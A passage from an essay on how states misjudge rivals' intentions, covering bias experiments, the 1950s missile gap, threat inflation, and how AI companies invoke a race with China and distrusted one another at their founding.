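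In May 1956, the Soviet Union announced it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles attributed the cut to economic need and said he would rather the men stood guard than made atomic bombs. If the Soviet Union had enlarged its army instead, he would presumably have taken that as a threat. Holsti, borrowing a phrase from Henry Kissinger, called this the "inherent bad faith" model, in which an observer treats a rival's hostile acts as proof of bad character and its friendly acts as proof of weakness or trickery.

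Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how far such a reading can lead someone astray. After each move by the rival, the odds that it is an aggressor should change like this:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{move} \mid \text{aggressor})}{P(\text{move} \mid \text{security seeker})}$$

Suppose an aggressor makes hostile moves 80 per cent of the time and conciliatory moves 20 per cent, while a frightened security seeker makes hostile moves 40 per cent of the time and conciliatory moves 60 per cent. A hostile move should double the odds that the rival is an aggressor, and a conciliatory move should cut them to a third. Two observers start at even odds that a rival is an aggressor. The rival is in fact a security seeker, and they watch it make ten typical moves, four hostile and six conciliatory.

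| | Effect of a hostile move | Effect of a conciliatory move | Odds after ten moves | Chance that the rival is an aggressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fair observer** | Doubles the odds | Cuts the odds to a third | 16 to 729 | 2 per cent |
| **Observer who assumes bad faith** | Doubles the odds | No effect | 16 to 1 | 94 per cent |

Both observers saw the same ten moves and read the four hostile ones correctly. The second gave the six conciliatory moves no weight, so he ends up almost certain of something false. He will also feel well informed, because he can list the four hostile moves and has an explanation for each of the other six.

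Dulles's explanation of the 1956 cut was partly right. Nikita Khrushchev did want more workers for the economy, and he expected missiles to do some of the army's job. An observer should also give little weight to a gesture that an aggressor could easily make. But a government that sends a million soldiers home to work in factories probably doesn't expect to need them soon, and Dulles seems not to have considered this.

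A belief can be true even if no evidence would change it. American officials who assumed in the 1980s that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, despite opponents' demands for better proof, were right. But they would have been just as sure if the Soviet Union had complied. People can hold the same sort of belief about their own government, explaining every aggressive thing it does as a mistake or a necessity.

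### Why one's own side looks innocent

People have, or think they have, direct access to their own intentions, but they have to infer other people's from their behaviour. The psychologist Emily Pronin calls people's excessive trust in this inner view the "introspection illusion". President Reagan's 1983 speech on missile defence fits this description. The illusion may also help explain why officials such as Acheson believed, as Jervis found, that only an aggressor could object to their arms.

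A second habit, according to Abbe, is that Western observers tend to attribute behaviour to character even when they know about outside pressure. In experiments, for example, Americans took a speech to reflect the speaker's real opinion even though they knew the speaker had been paid. She thinks the same habit misled the American authorities in Iraq in 2003. They assumed that senior members of Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath Party were true believers and purged them, though many people join a ruling party to improve their prospects. The purge made it much harder to build a stable state.

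Suspicion between countries may depend more on what people have learned about a particular rival, at school or from the news, than on a general habit of explaining behavior by character. Abbe reports that East Asians rely on character less than Americans do. Chinese newspapers explained murders more by the killer's circumstances, and American newspapers more by personality. Korean students who had to predict whether someone would help a stranger took account of the situation, which American students tended to ignore. If this habit were the main cause of suspicion, Chinese observers should be more charitable than American ones, but Abbe also reports that Chinese survey respondents take a much darker view of American intentions than Americans take of Chinese ones.

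Some people think that a whole nation has a fixed nature. In December 2020, the American senator Marsha Blackburn wrote that China had a 5,000-year history of cheating and stealing and that some things would never change. Xi Jinping said in 2014 that the Chinese people had no gene for invading others in their blood. Blackburn's claim implies that no treaty with China is worth signing, and Xi's implies that all of China's missiles are defensive. Racial stereotypes like these can replace the uncertainty behind the security dilemma with a false certainty, which is harder to correct because it doesn't depend on anything the rival does. But it is hard to show that they change policy, because politicians who talk like this usually have strategic reasons for their positions as well.

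*Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (2014), by Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges, reports five studies of 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. Participants rated how far each side in their conflict acted out of love for its own people or hatred of the other. On a scale from 1 to 4, Palestinians on average rated hatred as a motive for Israel's bombing of Gaza at 3.38, and love of Palestine as a motive for rocket attacks on Israel at 3.34, according to MPR News' *Want to solve the world's most heated disagreements?* (2014). Israelis strongly favored the reverse explanation, attributing love to their own side and hatred to the Palestinians. American partisans, whose conflict is much less violent, showed the same pattern when they explained their own party's conduct and the other party's.

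In these numbers, each people's account of its own motives is nearly the reverse of its enemy's account of them. The numbers don't establish why anyone actually fired a rocket or dropped a bomb, and a person may act from both motives. The bias could also change. *New School Study* (2014), a press release from Ginges's university, says that money could spur greater empathy. In that experiment, the researchers offered American partisans a bonus for judging the other party's motives accurately. Evidently, some people who give a hostile explanation can think of a better one when they have a reason to try.

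### Attacking out of fear

An attack can look hateful to its victim when the attacker was only afraid. *War or Peace?* (2017) separated hatred from fear with a game played for cash. In the game, 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students each faced a partner and knew only the partner's nationality. Either player could click a red button within thirty seconds. If neither did, each American player received $14. If one clicked, that player received $12, and the other got nothing and could not retaliate.

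Clicking therefore costs money unless the other player was about to click. Let $c$ be the chance that the other player will, and suppose that anyone who clicks at once gets in first. Waiting is then worth $14(1-c)$ dollars on average and clicking is worth 12, so clicking pays if

$$14(1-c) < 12, \quad \text{that is, } c > \tfrac{1}{7}$$

Even a player with no ill will should attack if they think there is about a 15 per cent chance that the other player will. Players were more suspicious of some opponents than others. Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more often than they attacked compatriots, and those who saw relations between the countries as more competitive attacked foreigners more often.

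To find out why players clicked the red button, the experimenters offered those who had clicked it a blue one instead, which also protected them but cost both players only $2. Players who only wanted to be safe would switch to blue, while those who wanted to hurt the other player would stay with red. The experimenters also asked players how likely they would be to click if the other player couldn't do anything to them. The strikes turned out to be mainly defensive.

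In a second study, 127 American adults watched a few minutes of real CNN interviews with experts before playing the game. A favourable account of economic ties between the United States and China reduced strikes on Chinese players, who were strangers and had done nothing to them. An unfavourable account made viewers angrier about China's rise and increased strikes. Nobody risked more than a few dollars, but the game has an advantage over surveys about real wars because researchers can offer its players a blue button, which they can't offer combatants.

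### Hawkish biases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued in 2007 that the known errors of human judgement mostly favour hawks, the advisers who recommend force or firmness. They listed the biases that psychologists had found and were surprised that all of them favoured hawks. People misread an adversary's motives, overrate their own side's strength, and overestimate their control over events.

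Another bias leads people to gamble to avoid a certain loss, even when the gamble is worse on average. Kahneman and Renshon asked readers to choose between losing $890 for certain and taking a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000. The gamble costs $900 on average, but most people take it because it offers some hope of losing nothing. A leader who is losing a war may fight on for the same reason. People also think less of an offer because an enemy made it. In one experiment, researchers showed Israeli Jews a peace proposal that Israel had written. Participants liked it less when the researchers told them that it came from the Palestinians.

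In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy reports experiments, which included American and Chinese participants, in which a sense of their own state's power made people see greater threats. He explains that people who feel powerful rely more on gut feeling and on what they already believe. If he is right, military superiority may not make a country less fearful, and a rival that hopes to be left alone once the other side feels strong enough will be disappointed.

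In three large experiments published in 2022, the Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer and three colleagues found that groups were as biased as individuals. They tested people's tendencies to take risks to avoid losses, to value an offer less because it comes from an enemy, and to see an adversary's harmful acts as intentional. Putting one member in charge of the group made little difference, and diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people.

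Haste also seems to matter. In other work by Kertzer with Brian Rathbun and Caleb Pomeroy, people who judged intuitively leaned towards the deterrence model, in which firmness prevents attack, while careful thinkers leaned more towards diplomacy. Part of the evidence came from an experiment that put people under time pressure. This is worrying because officials have the least time in a crisis, when the spiral model may matter most. But intuition is sometimes right, and careful thinkers can reason their way into trusting an aggressor.

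Kahneman and Renshon accepted that hawks are sometimes right. They claimed only that hawks persuade people more easily than their arguments deserve. Even that may be too general, because the biases they class as hawkish can also make a leader more conciliatory. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he thought Hitler would keep his word. Chamberlain was overconfident about both his judgement of character and his power to shape events, and this led him to make concessions. A government cannot work out from a list of biases whether its hawks or its doves are mistaken about a particular rival.

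The Carnegie Endowment's *Perception and Misperception in American and Chinese Views of the Other* (2015), which drew on surveys of elites and the public in both countries, found that a strong belief in one's own country's exceptional virtue does not necessarily predict a low opinion of the other country. Someone who accepts too easily that their own side is the "good guys" may therefore still judge the threat from the other side soberly.

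### Taking the rival's point of view

The obvious remedy is to imagine how things look to the other side. Herz and Butterfield disagreed about whether leaders could do this. Experiments can now partly test the question, at least on ordinary citizens.

In a 2012 study by Daniel Ames and colleagues, described by Abbe, American adults said they wanted the United States and China to both reduce military activity in the South China Sea, but they generally thought Chinese citizens would prefer that China escalate while the United States held back. In game theory terms, they attributed stag hunt preferences to themselves and prisoner's dilemma preferences to the Chinese. Americans who felt similar to Chinese people were more likely to think Chinese people shared their preferences.

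In 2016, Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek gave people in China and the United States matching scenarios, one set in the South China Sea and one around Hawaii. Respondents in both countries thought their own side was acting defensively and the other offensively, but Chinese respondents judged American intentions much more harshly than Americans judged Chinese intentions. The researchers asked some respondents to consider how the other side saw the situation before answering. Americans who did this became more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, while Chinese respondents became more willing to escalate.

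Trying to think like a rival gives people a more vivid picture of the rival they already believed in. It will calm them if they think the rival is frightened and alarm them if they think it is predatory. For example, someone who believes that the Americans are hostile will imagine a hostile American planner. If the Americans pull ships back, that person will conclude that the planner lacks resolve and that this is the moment to push.

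Smaller contests give similar results. Students in China's Zhejiang province who took their partner's perspective sent the partner more money in a cooperative game and less in a competitive one. Other researchers found that in competitive settings, thinking about the opponent's viewpoint made people more willing to lie because they expected to be cheated. But in a Canadian simulation of an arms race, players reached more peaceful outcomes when both tried to understand what the other thought. Sharing the other's feelings led to fewer peaceful outcomes.

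*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that uses data from earlier surveys and experiments in China and the United States, has more hopeful results. It reports that perspective taking reduces support for escalation and that nationalism increases it. The paper had not been peer-reviewed when it appeared, so for now the published experiment is the better guide.

The effect of taking the other side's viewpoint also depends on people's politics at home. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, a JOP Blog post by Don Casler and Dylan Groves, describes a study that asked nearly 5,000 Americans about joining a hypothetical treaty on climate change or nuclear weapons. Some were first told to take the viewpoint of China's or India's leader, which raised support only slightly on average. The effect was largest among independents and moderate Republicans, who hold their views on such treaties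 less firmly than strong partisans and start out less supportive than Democrats. The exercise seemed to work by making people feel warmer towards the other country rather than by helping them understand its strategy. That warmth may help a treaty pass, but it could mislead people about a country that means harm.

All these studies measure what people prefer after they try to understand someone else, while Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, measured whether the attempt succeeds. Half of her 839 American participants rated how climate change or illegal immigration might harm them, on nine scales including physical injury and loss of money. The other half guessed how people who worried about the issue would answer. She counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people had given, and compared the guesses with 500 sets of random ones.

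People who thought the issue was dangerous guessed well about others who worried about it. People who didn't think it was dangerous were right no more often than chance, but their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones, so they had apparently tried. Sharing the belief in the danger mattered more than sharing a party or an ideology. Asking people to think about the worriers' emotions before guessing did not significantly improve their guesses.

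These were Americans guessing about other Americans, and nobody was trying to deceive them. An American official who is certain that a missile shield threatens no one may find it at least as hard to work out what a Chinese planner fears, even if he sincerely tries. To see the danger, he would have to accept that the shield could help his own country attack, and he may be unwilling to do that.

People can judge the other side more accurately when they look for what they share with it. Abbe describes research by Shira Mor and colleagues in which American and British students overestimated how much Chinese students valued the group over the individual. American adults who first thought about their similarities with a Chinese student made better estimates. This worked because the two groups were alike in what the researchers measured. If a rival government had different aims, looking for similarities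 would make the estimate worse.

Reminding people of the theory doesn't seem to help much either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider factors that scholars expect to ease the dilemma, including clearly defensive weapons, trade, nuclear deterrence and the fact that each side's arms frighten the other. None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. A sentence in a questionnaire is a weak treatment, though, and actually having clearly defensive weapons or deep trade might do more than reading about them.

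### Leaders and officials

Most of this evidence comes from students and members of the public, who do not decide whether to build weapons. Leaders have more information, more practice and much more to lose. They also depend on advisers who choose what information they see, and they may have reached office partly because they were suspicious or sure of themselves.

The best general evidence on how differently political elites and ordinary citizens make decisions comes from Kertzer's 2022 analysis of 162 pairs of experimental results, in which researchers had given both groups the same treatment. He concluded that political scientists overstate the difference. Where the two groups hold different opinions, it is often because elites are a different mix of people, not because they have special expertise. The experiments on citizens are therefore more relevant to governments than they first appear,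 although even elites do not bear responsibility for a real war when they answer a questionnaire.

Elites are not especially good at judging what other people think, either. Kertzer and four colleagues compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy specialists and 13,687 members of the public, conducted between 2004 and 2024. The specialists consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. They misjudged their own compatriots even though they had opinion polls to consult, and no such polls exist for a foreign leadership's intentions. Swaine, Odell and colleagues (2013) surveyed both elites and the public in China and the United States and found little strategic trust between the two countries.

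Kertzer and three other political scientists studied 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and estimated how hawkish 1,134 officials were. Presidents chose more confrontational policies when hawks dominated the discussion, even after allowing for the president's own leanings. A bias among advisers could therefore affect policy, though the study doesn't prove that the hawks were biased, because some of the threats they described were real.

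Kertzer, Brutger and Quek collected their data in 2016, when Americans were less suspicious of China than they later became. The share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 per cent in 2024, according to Abbe. By 2026, 27 per cent had a favourable view of China, up from 14 per cent in 2023, but 71 per cent still had an unfavourable one. Abbe suggests that Americans might now react more as the Chinese respondents did then, but testing this would require repeating the experiment.

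At least one detailed study describes officials who seem to have changed how they saw a rival. For *The Empathic Foundations of Security Dilemma De-escalation*, Baker (2019) interviewed former members of the Obama administration about relations with Iran between 2009 and 2016. He argues that several came to understand Iran's fears and the American part in causing them, and that this helped change American policy and lead to an agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. During those years the United States stopped insisting that Iran give up uranium enrichment altogether and accepted a limited amount under inspection.

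Most accounts of the agreement give more credit to economic sanctions, and Baker does not claim to have proved otherwise. Negotiators have an obvious reason to remember themselves as having been understanding, and interviews with American officials cannot show what Iran's leaders were thinking. Still, sanctions alone explain Iran's concessions better than they explain those of the United States. President Trump, who thought the agreement far too generous to Iran, withdrew from it in 2018.

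## Who gains when a threat is overstated

Fear and bias can make a government unintentionally overestimate a rival, but some people also benefit when a rival seems frightening. An air force gets more aircraft, a candidate gets an issue to campaign on, and a company gets a contract or avoids a regulation. Those who benefit may use the good-guys justification even when they feel little fear.

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence available at the time supports. An official who claims certainty on thin evidence inflates the threat, even if he turns out to be right. Frisch and Peierls did not inflate the threat of a German bomb, because they admitted that they had no information about one.

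### Lying, self-deception and selective emphasis

In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had "organized the mass production" of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter (1975), counts only four Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1960. Khrushchev must have known that he had very few missiles. Here the rival himself exaggerated the threat, because he wanted Washington to think he was stronger than he was.

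People can exaggerate a threat without saying anything false, by emphasising some facts and leaving out others. According to Parkinson and Potter, the American defence secretary, Neil McElroy, testified in 1959 that the Soviet Union might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress the following January that there was no gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. A politician who kept quoting McElroy without mentioning Gates would have misled his audience, even if he quoted McElroy accurately.

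A self-deceived speaker believes the claim partly because it suits him. He accepts welcome evidence quickly and looks hard for faults in the rest. The unconscious biases that psychologists study can affect an observer who has nothing to gain, but self-deception should follow people's interests, so officials with opposite interests should read the same evidence in opposite ways.

Private papers may reveal that someone lied about a threat, but they won't reveal that an officer deceived himself, because he will have written in private what he said in public. If someone quotes an intelligence estimate selectively, publishing the whole estimate would correct the misleading impression, but governments usually keep such estimates secret for decades.

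### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, a few weeks later. That December, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might be a "crash" effort. For the next four years, American politicians argued about the "missile gap", a Soviet lead that many of them expected or thought already existed.

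A panel of missile experts advising the CIA had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by July 1959, but there had been only 15 by the time it met that August. The panel concluded that the Soviets were working at a "deliberate" pace, but still thought they could have as many as 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962.

Analysts had almost no direct evidence that the Soviets were deploying missiles. In the State Department's 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, they admitted that "an exhaustive re-examination" had not established a production rate or positively identified any operational unit or launch site apart from the test range. They still believed series production had begun, because nearly three years had passed since the first tests, most tests had succeeded, and the Soviets were now testing more often. They thought all this lent credibility to Khrushchev's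 boast, which became part of the American case.

The agencies could not agree on a single forecast in August 1960. According to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, favoured 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force's intelligence chief 700, and his Army and Navy counterparts 200. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the corresponding forecasts for mid-1961. The table compares these with earlier and later estimates and with the number of launchers that analysts eventually established.

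| Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, agencies jointly | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA director | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| September 1961, agencies jointly | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
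| **Actual number** | **4** | **91** |

The forecasts of August 1960 matched the services' budget interests. The Air Force owned America's bombers and ICBMs and would have spent much of any money voted to close the gap. The Army and Navy competed with it for funds. The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote that much of the evidence was negative, and that to reject it as insufficient "leads to unrealistic over-estimation." He was proved right a year later, but even the Army's forecast for mid-1961 was twelve times too high.

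Self-interest explains why the forecasts differed much better than it explains why they were all too high. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its forecast for mid-1961 was nearly 40 times too high. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. American analysts did not know this, and their strongest evidence, the continuing tests of the first model, suggested the opposite. Analysts also had more to fear from predicting too few missiles than too many.

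Politicians had their own uses for the higher numbers. On 29 January 1960, Dulles testified at a joint Senate hearing chaired by Lyndon Johnson, who wanted to know why the administration had changed its "yardstick" for measuring the threat. Johnson and Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who also questioned Dulles, both wanted the Democratic nomination for president that year.

In his 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy told voters that the Republicans had let the country fall behind the Soviet Union in missiles. President Eisenhower had U-2 spy plane photographs that showed no large Soviet deployment, but he would not reveal them. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, briefed Kennedy during the campaign, and historians disagree about how much Kennedy learned. He may well have believed the charge, but it was useful to him either way. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert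 McNamara, told reporters he had found no missile gap. The White House denied that anyone had reached a conclusion, and in March Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles.

Satellite photographs settled the question that summer. The agencies cut their estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, dated September 1961. They also noted that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength".

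The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented again and put the number at about 50. One of his reasons, given in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), was that "the USSR's current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability." Khrushchev was behaving aggressively over Berlin, but he could have been bluffing. The dissent looks more like self-deception than lying, because it appeared in a top secret document for colleagues who had the same photographs and could check it.

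Some people also gained from the scare without spreading it. According to an unsigned history on Weapons and Warfare, General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile programme, did not help spread the alarm, although it eased the limits on his budget. The Air Force was right that the Soviets would build a large force, but they did so later and more slowly than it had said. A later estimate from the State Department's files put Soviet strength at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. By then the United States had several times as many.

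### How people come to believe their own propaganda

The American political scientist Jack Snyder offered a general account of such episodes in *Myths of Empire* (1991). He asked why great powers so often expand, arm and make enemies until they are worse off than when they began. His explanation starts with groups such as a navy, an arms industry or a colonial lobby, each of which stands to gain a great deal from its own programme while the burden is spread across everyone else. These groups also tend to know more about the subject than the public does, so they can shape what the public hears.

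Usually no single group is strong enough to get its way, so groups trade favours. Suppose three groups each propose a programme worth 5 to themselves. Each programme costs each of the other two groups 1 and the rest of the country 6. On its own, a programme has one supporter and many opponents. If the three groups agree to back all three programmes, each gains $5 - 2 = 3$, and the rest of the country loses 18.

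Snyder's main example was Germany before 1914. Heavy industry and the navy wanted battleships, landowners wanted tariffs on imported grain, and the army wanted a plan for a rapid offensive. The battleships alarmed Britain, the tariffs hurt Russia and the war plan threatened France. Germany ended up with more enemies than any of these groups would have chosen.

The parties to such a bargain can't win public support by describing it openly, so they justify it with what Snyder calls strategic myths. They say that security requires expansion, that attack has the advantage, or that a small loss anywhere will lead to collapse everywhere. In another common myth, the enemy is a "paper tiger", dangerous enough to require immediate action but weak enough to give way if the country acts firmly.

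The myths also have an unplanned effect, which Snyder called blowback. A group that repeats a story for years recruits people who find it convincing and promotes those who tell it well, and later members learn it as fact. Leaders who never believed the story may be unable to back down because they have persuaded the voters. Snyder thought the problem was worst where a few groups with narrow interests shared power, as in imperial Germany and in Japan before the Second World War. He thought it was milder in democracies, where voters harmed by a policy can vote the government out.

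Blowback explains how a self-serving claim can be sincere, but it makes the theory hard to test. An official counts as a propagandist if his private papers show that he doubted a myth, or as a victim of blowback if they show that he believed it. A fair test would require that the interest came before the belief and that people without the interest did not share the belief. The missile gap fails the second part, since the CIA shared the belief. Realists have also objected that Snyder gives too little weight to real danger. Germany did have hostile powers on two sides in 1914, even if it had helped to make them hostile.

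### Selling the race with China

In April 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim published a study of how American technology companies have used the idea of an AI race with China. Lu set out much of the evidence in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer, which Hashim edits. According to Lu, the companies have used the race to ask for lighter regulation, government contracts and export controls.

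Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was already using competition with China to argue against regulation in 2018. Testifying to the Senate after a scandal over his users' data, he warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. According to The Wire China, companies have cited the race in asking for new energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted material, and OpenAI later warned that without such access "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI".

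Executives at companies that sell to the military have warned of foreign competition in AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Alex Karp of the software company Palantir said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

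On export controls, Lu discusses a national AI commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In 2021 the commission recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and people who had worked at the commission and at research centres with similar views helped design the policy. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes a similar change, in which the AI race was first used to argue against regulation and later also to argue for subsidies, investment and export controls.

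This is good evidence that many people who warned about China also wanted something from Washington and often got it, but weaker evidence that the warnings produced the policies. Defence budgets for AI might have risen anyway as the technology improved. Lu cites an Axios report that Biden's senior officials cared above all about keeping China from getting ahead in AI, but this doesn't show who persuaded them. Lu also accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

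Lu also discloses an interest. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks that also funds the centre where Lu works. This funding could incline the publication to attack arguments against AI regulation. The foundation also funded two of the research centres that Lu names as influences on Biden's export controls, gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Lu discloses these ties and still criticises those influences, which is some evidence of independence.

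In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety rules because it must win the AI race. He quotes Vice President Vance's warning in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and OpenAI's warning to the White House about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030." He also mentions a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which passed the House of Representatives in May 2025 but did not become law.

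According to Abiri, the argument rests on three assumptions: that a lead gained through speed will last, that regulation slows companies down a great deal, and that a country is safer overall without the rules. He thinks all three are false. He cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, as evidence that a lead may not last. He argues that regulation can help companies, and gives the example of environmental standards, which he thinks helped to create electric car makers such as Tesla and BYD. He also argues that a country without safety rules makes it easier for its enemies to obtain tools for disinformation and biological weapons.

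Only part of this bears on threat inflation. If Chinese models are 2 per cent behind, the companies are right that China is close, but they exaggerate how long any lead would last. The analogy with cars is also uncertain, because pollution rules gave buyers a reason to want a different product, and safety testing may not. Abiri says that the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it suits companies that want freedom and politicians who want a simple story. That is plausible, but his main evidence concerns whether deregulation works, and a mistaken policy can survive even if nobody benefits from it. Judging arguments by the interests of the people who make them would also be a poor way to answer Abiri, who could then be dismissed because he works at a Chinese state university.

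Exaggerating a threat can also help create it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to race if the story of a race becomes widely accepted.

### When an interested speaker is right

*The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece published by Common Dreams in autumn 2026, calls the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation" by executives and officials who need to justify an unpopular industry. The evidence about lobbying cannot support that claim. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, also thinks Washington has misunderstood the contest, but grants that the competition and the risks are real.

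A warning is weaker evidence when the speaker profits from it, but that doesn't make it false. Suppose a company that profits from alarm says China is close behind in 95 per cent of cases where that is true and 80 per cent of cases where it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the warning multiplies the odds by $0.95/0.80$, or about 1.2, so a listener who thought the claim 50 per cent likely should move only to about 54 per cent. Now suppose a company that would lose money by giving the warning gives it in 60 per cent of cases where it is true and 10 per cent of cases where it isn't. Its warning multiplies the odds by 6 and should move the same listener to about 86 per cent. Even the first warning is weak evidence for the claim, so a critic who treats the company's motive as a refutation is mistaken.

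Some people who warn about China support policies that cost their own companies money. At an event in September 2025, Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, said her company's most advanced chips "should be export controlled", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Those controls cost AMD sales. She also wanted to sell less advanced chips abroad so that other countries would build on American technology. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said at the same event that selling such chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". A ban on those sales would cost Anthropic much less, because it buys chips and competes with the Chinese companies that would go without them.

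Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has used the rivalry to support the opposite policy. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded President Trump to lift a ban on one of the company's chips by arguing that America is better off if China depends on American designs. Amodei and Huang agree that the United States has to stay ahead of China, but each recommends the policy that suits his company.

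Companies have also asked to be regulated. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Getting a licence would have taken OpenAI time and money, though the requirement would probably have hurt smaller competitors more. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, found a recurring belief that American companies were doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's values. Companies could use this patriotic argument against the kind of regulation Altman requested in the same hearings.

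A government that discounts every alarming claim can underestimate a real threat. On 20 September 1949 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union might have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. The Soviets had already exploded one on 29 August. An American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from the explosion before the CIA issued its report, and Truman announced the test three days after the report. General Groves had expected the Soviets to need as long as twenty years.

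Some people had reasons to welcome those low estimates. Truman was holding down military spending, and Groves had tried to keep the American monopoly by maintaining secrecy and buying up much of the world's uranium. People can also gain when a threat is understated. Today, for example, a chipmaker that wants to sell to China gains if Washington thinks the danger is small.

After the missile gap, American analysts again underestimated the Soviets. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that the Pentagon's forecasts of Soviet ICBM numbers from 1962 onwards had mostly been too low. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. Anyone who had concluded in 1961 that high estimates of Soviet missile numbers came only from the Air Force's wish for a larger budget would have missed the build-up.

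## Whether the builder is better than its rivals and stays so

Even if a company is right that a rival is dangerous, it can justify building the technology itself only if it would use the technology well and continue to do so (the merit premise). Since 2015, several AI companies and two governments have claimed to be the better builder, and enough time has passed to check whether some of them kept their promises.

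### Companies founded out of distrust

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. The founders already worried about the dangers of advanced AI. They reportedly made the sale conditional on an ethics board and a ban on military use of their work.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email became public after Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. In it, Altman did not explain why anyone else would be a better builder than Google.

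When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation that December, they argued that as a nonprofit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", it could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. This was a better argument than a claim to good character, because outsiders can check whether an organisation has shareholders.

The founders were blunter in private. Musk wrote in a 2016 email that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The email is good evidence that he feared DeepMind, but not that his fear was justified. DeepMind's decision in 2022 to give away its predicted structures of nearly all known proteins counts somewhat against that fear, but giving away a scientific database is much easier than giving up control of a system that could dominate others.

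By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had begun to suspect each other. They wanted a for-profit arm to raise money, and Musk wanted to control it, at least at first. That September two of the other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to him that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and so thought it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also told Altman they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk left the board the following February.

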